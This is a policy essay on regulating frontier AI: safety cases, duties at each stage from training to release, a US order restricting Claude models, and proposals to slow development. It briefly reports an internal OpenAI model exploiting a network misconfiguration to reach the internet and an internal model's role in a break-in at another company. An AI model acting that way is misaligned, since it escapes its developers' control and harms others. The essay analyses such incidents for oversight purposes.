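Under a second approach, developers provide evidence but don't have to prove safety. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called this "trust but verify", and California's SB 53 follows it. In their November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer and colleagues explain that the law lets developers design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, and relies on them to disclose the evidence behind those practices. Public bodies can then check the developers' claims.

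The approach is to improve the evidence instead of just waiting for it. In the example above, disclosure would take little effort and would reduce the share of dangers a study misses.

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) similarly recommend starting with broad principles, such as a duty to make models safe and secure, because detailed rules soon go out of date and encourage companies to tick boxes. They think regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at specifying them in advance. But they assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, so they want regulators and outside experts to watch developers closely. They expect the rules to become more specific over time.

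Disclosure works only as well as the information behind it. Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* notes that the California report found "systemic opacity in key areas" of what companies publish. A company also can't disclose what it doesn't know. Anthropic overlooked the contractor platforms in its February 2026 risk report, and an outside reader would have had no reason to ask about them.

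The people who test AI systems also need to be independent. Lorica compares private AI testers to the credit rating agencies that gave good ratings to risky mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis while taking payment from the banks that issued them.

Even a good outside review may change little. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report in which the company argued that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR used some non-public material and concluded: "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." The review appeared about three months after the report, and SB 53 does not require a developer to withdraw a model when a reviewer finds the developer's argument weak.

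### Requiring developers to show safety first

The strictest approach requires a developer to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain has required safety cases from operators of offshore oil and gas platforms since the 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. According to Clymer and colleagues in *Safety Cases* (2024), an AI developer could argue that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that its safeguards would prevent one, or that the model would behave safely even though it could do harm.

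For Opus 4, the main claim might have been that releasing the model would not significantly help a novice make a biological weapon. Anthropic could have supported that claim if the model had done poorly on the tests. Once a model does well on them, the developer has to rely on its safeguards and show that they cover every route to the model and that attackers rarely get past them. A requirement to list every route might have revealed the contractor platforms.

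Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is close to a safety case. It argues that the company's safeguards met the ASL-3 standard. But Anthropic set the standard, made the argument and accepted it. If the law required a safety case, a regulator would judge the argument and could reject it.

This puts the burden of uncertainty on the party that creates the risk and knows most about it. Sunstein's objection also applies here, because a regulator that looks only at the danger of release will ignore what people lose while they wait. No developer can prove that a danger is zero, so the law would have to state how much risk is acceptable. Small developers might struggle to afford the work, and the regulator would need enough experts to find the flaws in a long technical argument.

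A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case was about a year old. In 2009 the official review, led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people who prepared the safety case had missed the fire hazard because they assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

A regulator can set different burdens of proof for different rules. It makes sense to require incident reports and basic security without any proof of danger, because they cost little and the regulator can drop the requirements if they prove unnecessary. The case for demanding proof of safety is strongest when a developer wants to publish the parameters of a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, because nobody can undo the publication if later evidence shows it was a mistake.

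## At which stage should duties apply?

Regulators also have to decide when each duty should begin. A developer typically plans a large model for months, trains it for two to six months, and may then use it internally before any customer sees it.

### Before training

Before training, a regulator can examine only a plan, which becomes definite gradually. Erben and colleagues describe what a developer usually knows at each point.

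| Time before training | What the developer knows | Uncertainty about total compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 12 months | Ideas for the design, approximate size, the most compute it could use | Very high |
| 1 to 3 months | The design, rough size and amount of training data | Substantial |
| 2 to 6 weeks | Detailed settings, tested on smaller models | Some |
| Days to 2 weeks | The final configuration, with chips committed | Little |

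They recommend that the developer first notify the regulator when it has decided how much compute to allocate, which they say is typically three to four weeks before training. The developer would send a more detailed report after training and another once the model is final. By their timeline, some developers will still be running trial experiments when they send the first notice, so its figures may change. That matters little if a notice takes almost no effort to file and the developer can correct it.

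The AI Act's two-week deadline can allow a developer to give notice after training has begun. A developer that became sure one week before training that its model would exceed the threshold could wait until a week into training.

Whether a few weeks matter depends on what the regulator wants to do. Even a notice on the first day of training usually leaves time to assemble a team of testers before the model is finished. But a regulator that wants to check the company's security before there is a model to steal needs the notice before training starts.

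The notice would include the number and type of chips, their expected utilisation, the shortest and longest likely training times, and the expected completion date. Erben and colleagues also mention a proposal to make developers predict their models' test results. A regulator could impose extra requirements on developers that predicted badly. Since nobody forecasts particular abilities well, many developers would do badly, and the errors might be more useful for choosing what to test closely than for deciding who faces extra requirements.

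Some developers may stop training models in separate runs and instead update one model continuously. Their training would then have no start date to count back from. Erben and colleagues suggest that these developers give notice when they commit to a training programme that they expect to exceed the threshold within a set period.

### During training

Developers save copies of a model as it trains, and testers can examine them. A law could require tests each time the compute used so far doubles. A run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP would have tests at 1, 2, 4 and 8 × 10^25, which would avoid a large untested jump like the one between the two biggest GPT-3 models. These tests would probably understate the final model's abilities, because an unfinished model has not been through post-training. They are better for spotting a trend, such as a rising number of completed steps in a simulated attack, than for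 declaring a model safe.

A model can also cause trouble while it is still in the developer's training systems. Lorica reports that in September 2026 an internal OpenAI model exploited a network misconfiguration to gain limited internet access, and that OpenAI paused some training while it strengthened its safeguards. Lorica considers rules on training security the least controversial of the current proposals. These rules would include requirements to report serious incidents involving internal models and to reassess security regularly.

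A developer can also delay training to improve its security. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed pre-training its next model from November to January. The company said the delay let it move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

The postponement does much less to slow AI progress, because Anthropic's other research continues. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median estimate of a two-to-three-day delay in dangerous capabilities, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress and favours slowing it down.

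### During internal use

Many rules apply only once a developer offers a model to customers. Before then, the developer may use the model to write code, run experiments and act on the company's computers, and may never release it. OpenAI's own report found that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role" in the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, as Andrš (2026) notes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*.

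An internal model can also help build its successor, a process called recursive self-improvement. The Straits Times reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. At twice the usual pace, a company that used a model internally for six months would make a year's progress before any duty tied to release applied. A release-based rule could also encourage secrecy, since a company could keep its best model for research and sell a weaker one.

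It is disputed whether the EU's AI Act covers models that a developer uses only internally. The Act's duties apply to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, and Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a model is placed on the market. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers think this exemption covers the companies' tests. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but OpenAI did not intend its test to reach the real world.

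Andrš argues that the Act may still apply to models that a company never releases. The Act's introductory text partly supports this. It says that the rules don't cover a developer's own use of a model if that use is purely internal, is not essential for providing a product or service to others, and does not affect people's rights. A model that does much of the work on a company's next product might fail the second condition, and one that breaks into another company's systems might fail the third. But introductory text only guides how courts read the law and can't create a duty by itself.

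The European Commission may soon have to take a position on when duties apply. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

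Campaigners and researchers have urged EU leaders to use every power in the Act if necessary, including fining companies and removing models from the market. Removal would have no effect on a model that was never on the market, but a fine could still influence the company if the Commission can show that the Act applied.

A new law could avoid this dispute by stating that its duties begin before internal use. Developers would then have to test a model before giving it access to their code and research systems. This would delay their own work, and the tests would miss problems that appear only when the model has real access. Developers could catch some of these problems by expanding the model's access in stages and monitoring what it does.

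### At release

By the time of release, testers can examine a finished model together with its safeguards. Laws can have the government offer a review at this stage, require one, or decide whether to grant a licence.

The United States offers a voluntary review under Executive Order 14409. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that President Trump rejected an earlier draft, which allowed 90 days for the review, over concerns about innovation. The final order allows 30 days. It doesn't specify what happens if officials run out of time or disagree with the developer about a danger. The developer can apparently release the model anyway, although it may fear legal or financial retaliation. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of the agencies designing the tests, has lost a third of its staff under the Trump administration.

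Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June Dario Amodei called for mandatory tests covering hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. Under his November plan, government agencies or outside organisations they license would run the tests. The government could block a release, and also internal training or use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

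Under that plan, the developer must take the tests but can release the model unless the government blocks it. If a licence is required, the developer has to wait until the government agrees. The difference matters most when the regulator is slow. Suppose a thorough review takes 90 days, but the law gives the government only 30 days to block a release. The developer could then release the model when only a third of the review is done. A licence requirement would keep the model off the market for all 90 days, but people who would have benefited from it would also have to wait.

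Either system needs reliable tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises an OpenAI proposal for explaining in detail how federal law would override state law while giving much less detail about how to measure danger, where to set thresholds and who would do the assessments. The institute argues that much of this work will fall to policymakers. Until they do it, a licensing office would have to rely heavily on its own judgement, and companies could reasonably complain that its decisions were arbitrary.

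### After release

Once people are using a model, the regulator can learn from what goes wrong. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as Constantin (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*. Incident reports can reveal abilities that nobody tested for, but they are less useful for rare disasters because the first report might come after the disaster.

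The response also depends on where the model runs. If it runs on the developer's servers, the developer can add a filter, cut off some users or switch the model off for everyone. If the developer has published the weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model without any connection to the developer. Websites can delete the weights, but people who already have them can keep using them and pass them on. The developer can publish a safer version but cannot make anyone install it. Any test that might lead to a ban on an open-weight model therefore has to come before publication.

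### The order restricting Claude Fable 5

A government can sometimes intervene after release without a law written for AI. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to the models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 is the public version of Mythos 5, which can find flaws in software.

According to the Brennan Center, the department relied on its power to control exports of sensitive technology. It apparently acted because another company had warned that foreign adversaries could get around the models' restrictions on finding software flaws. The department's order came ten days after Executive Order 14409, before the government could have set up the tests the executive order called for.

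Export controls let the department act quickly, but they are poorly matched to the danger. The suspension covered foreigners, including those with legitimate work, and left American criminals with access. The suspension was possible only because the models ran on servers Anthropic controlled.

The lack of a set procedure also made the government's motives harder to judge. In February the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, after the company refused to drop limits on the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found that label unconstitutional. Some people suspected that this dispute had influenced the Fable 5 order, but allies of the administration denied it.

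The Brennan Center's account dates from four days after the order and gives no end date or outcome. The case is therefore evidence that the government can restrict a model quickly, but not that doing so made anyone safer. Amodei's plan would keep the power to intervene but require a defined administrative process, so that officials could not make "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

### Proposals to slow development

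Several proposals from late 2026 would go beyond testing and slow the development of new models. Amodei set one out in November. On 7 December, California legislators introduced two bills, which Mowshowitz (2026) examines in *RTFB* and Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) summarises. A third bill, SB 11, would impose a moratorium, which KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes as temporary and aimed at self-improving AI.

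| Proposal | Trigger | Main duties | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's plan | A new frontier model, with a wait for those that are much more capable | Assess risks when training and internal use begin, accept outside testing and resident evaluators, wait 60 to 90 days before the model helps improve future ones | Slower research, and the risk that the government blocks a model |
| AB 1 | A model above 10^25 FLOP | Assess and address severe risks before internal use or release, accept evaluators assigned by the state, obey emergency orders to suspend a model | Delays before internal use, and the work of hosting evaluators |
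| SB 27 | Over $1 billion a year in frontier research spending and a model above 10^25 FLOP | Limit the share of compute used for frontier research, delay the use of new models in that research, publish monthly reports | Less research, by an amount that depends on figures still blank in the bill |
| Moratorium | Self-improving AI | Stop the work | The loss of whatever benefits the work would have brought |

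AB 1 would strengthen SB 53 by lowering its compute threshold tenfold and treating recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. AB 1 would not automatically slow a company that passed its assessments. SB 27's limits would apply whether or not anyone had found a particular model dangerous.

### How much time a wait would buy

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of Amodei's waiting period as an experiment. Lifland estimates that 14-day waits would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find similar delays for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In their analysis, a 60-day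 wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The two analyses only weakly confirm each other because both use the AI Futures Project's model.

The delays are short because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Suppose AI help doubles the speed of research every 180 days. Researchers using models 60 days behind the newest would work at about 79% of full speed, and those 14 days behind at about 95%. The same wait slows research more as progress accelerates. If research speed doubled every 60 days, a 60-day wait would halve it.

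In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a 60-day wait as one of several measures. Gould and Bostock point out that this is far shorter than the extra year or two that he argued in an earlier essay could greatly reduce the danger, but his plan would let a government agency lengthen the wait substantially.

SB 27 adds a cap on research compute, which would have a more immediate effect. If a company uses 60% of its compute for research and the cap is 30%, its research compute falls by half at once. But the cap limits only research's share of compute, so the company could restore its old level of research by doubling its total compute. The regulator would have to keep lowering the cap to hold research steady.

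### Objections to the California bills

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who advised one of the bill's sponsors, support it in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026) but list several ways around it. They worry most that the limits apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. They think a new model just below that threshold could already outperform the older, larger models that a company would be allowed to use under a delay of several months.

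That may overstate the problem. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, a new model trained with 10^25 FLOP would match one trained with about 3 × 10^25 six months earlier, which is still far below the roughly 5 × 10^26 used in the largest known run. The loophole becomes more serious if small models can make up the difference by learning from larger ones.

A company could also let a start-up do research with its newest model and then use the results. The cap would start in April 2027, but independent verification of companies' reports would not start until October 2028. The state could seek fines of $1 million per violation per day, or a percentage of worldwide revenue if that is higher, but the bill leaves the percentage blank.

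Lorica objects to proposals to pause recursive self-improvement because nobody has defined it clearly. Companies already use coding agents to improve their training software, and it is unclear whether a pause would cover that or an agent that runs experiments and picks the best results. A waiting period avoids part of this problem by restricting any use of a new model in frontier research for a fixed time. Regulators would still have to decide what counts as frontier research, and Lifland and colleagues call SB 27's definition of the delay somewhat vague.

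Lorica also doubts that several months of public use should come before internal research, because customers don't have access to a company's training systems and may never encounter the risks that access creates. This is a good reason not to treat the waiting period itself as a safety test, though a developer could run one during that time. Lorica considers short delays for testing a reasonable compromise.

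Mowshowitz disputes another common complaint, that strict rules protect the leading companies from competition. He argues that the meaningful restrictions in AB 1 and SB 27 apply only to frontier companies, so they would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. Smaller rivals would be free to catch up, which answers the complaint but means the slowdown might not last.

### Slowing down or stopping

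Some critics think Amodei's plan is far too weak. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver has to stop, not just slow down a little. In Congress, a bill announced in September 2026 would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026).

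Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that a pause would deprive people of great benefits, and that careful companies can build advanced AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China. If China refused, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without falling behind. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) adds that an American slowdown would also slow Chinese companies, because they would have less capable American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. This could reduce China's gain from an American pause, but Chinese companies would continue their own research.

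The two sides disagree most about how long it will take to make very capable AI safe. Amodei thinks good choices can make the risks very small, while Lifland expects that making them so small will take many years of slower progress, longer than the American lead over China. If Lifland is right, a wait of 60 to 90 days is mainly useful as practice for a longer one, but a long pause would give up benefits for little extra safety if Amodei is right.

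*How to pace the US frontier* treats a pause as a stopgap and also discusses a limit on risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. A company that stayed at that limit for a year would run a total risk of about 11% (1 − 0.99^12). Outside assessors would also have to estimate a probability that no existing test can measure. Waiting periods and limits on compute are cruder, but an inspector can check them.

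Federal law could override the California bills before they have much effect. Newsweek reports that a draft of the Great American AI Act, which nobody has formally introduced, would block state laws on AI model development for three years. Amodei opposes broad restrictions on state laws and argues that federal rules should mainly set a minimum, leaving states free to go further in most areas (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).
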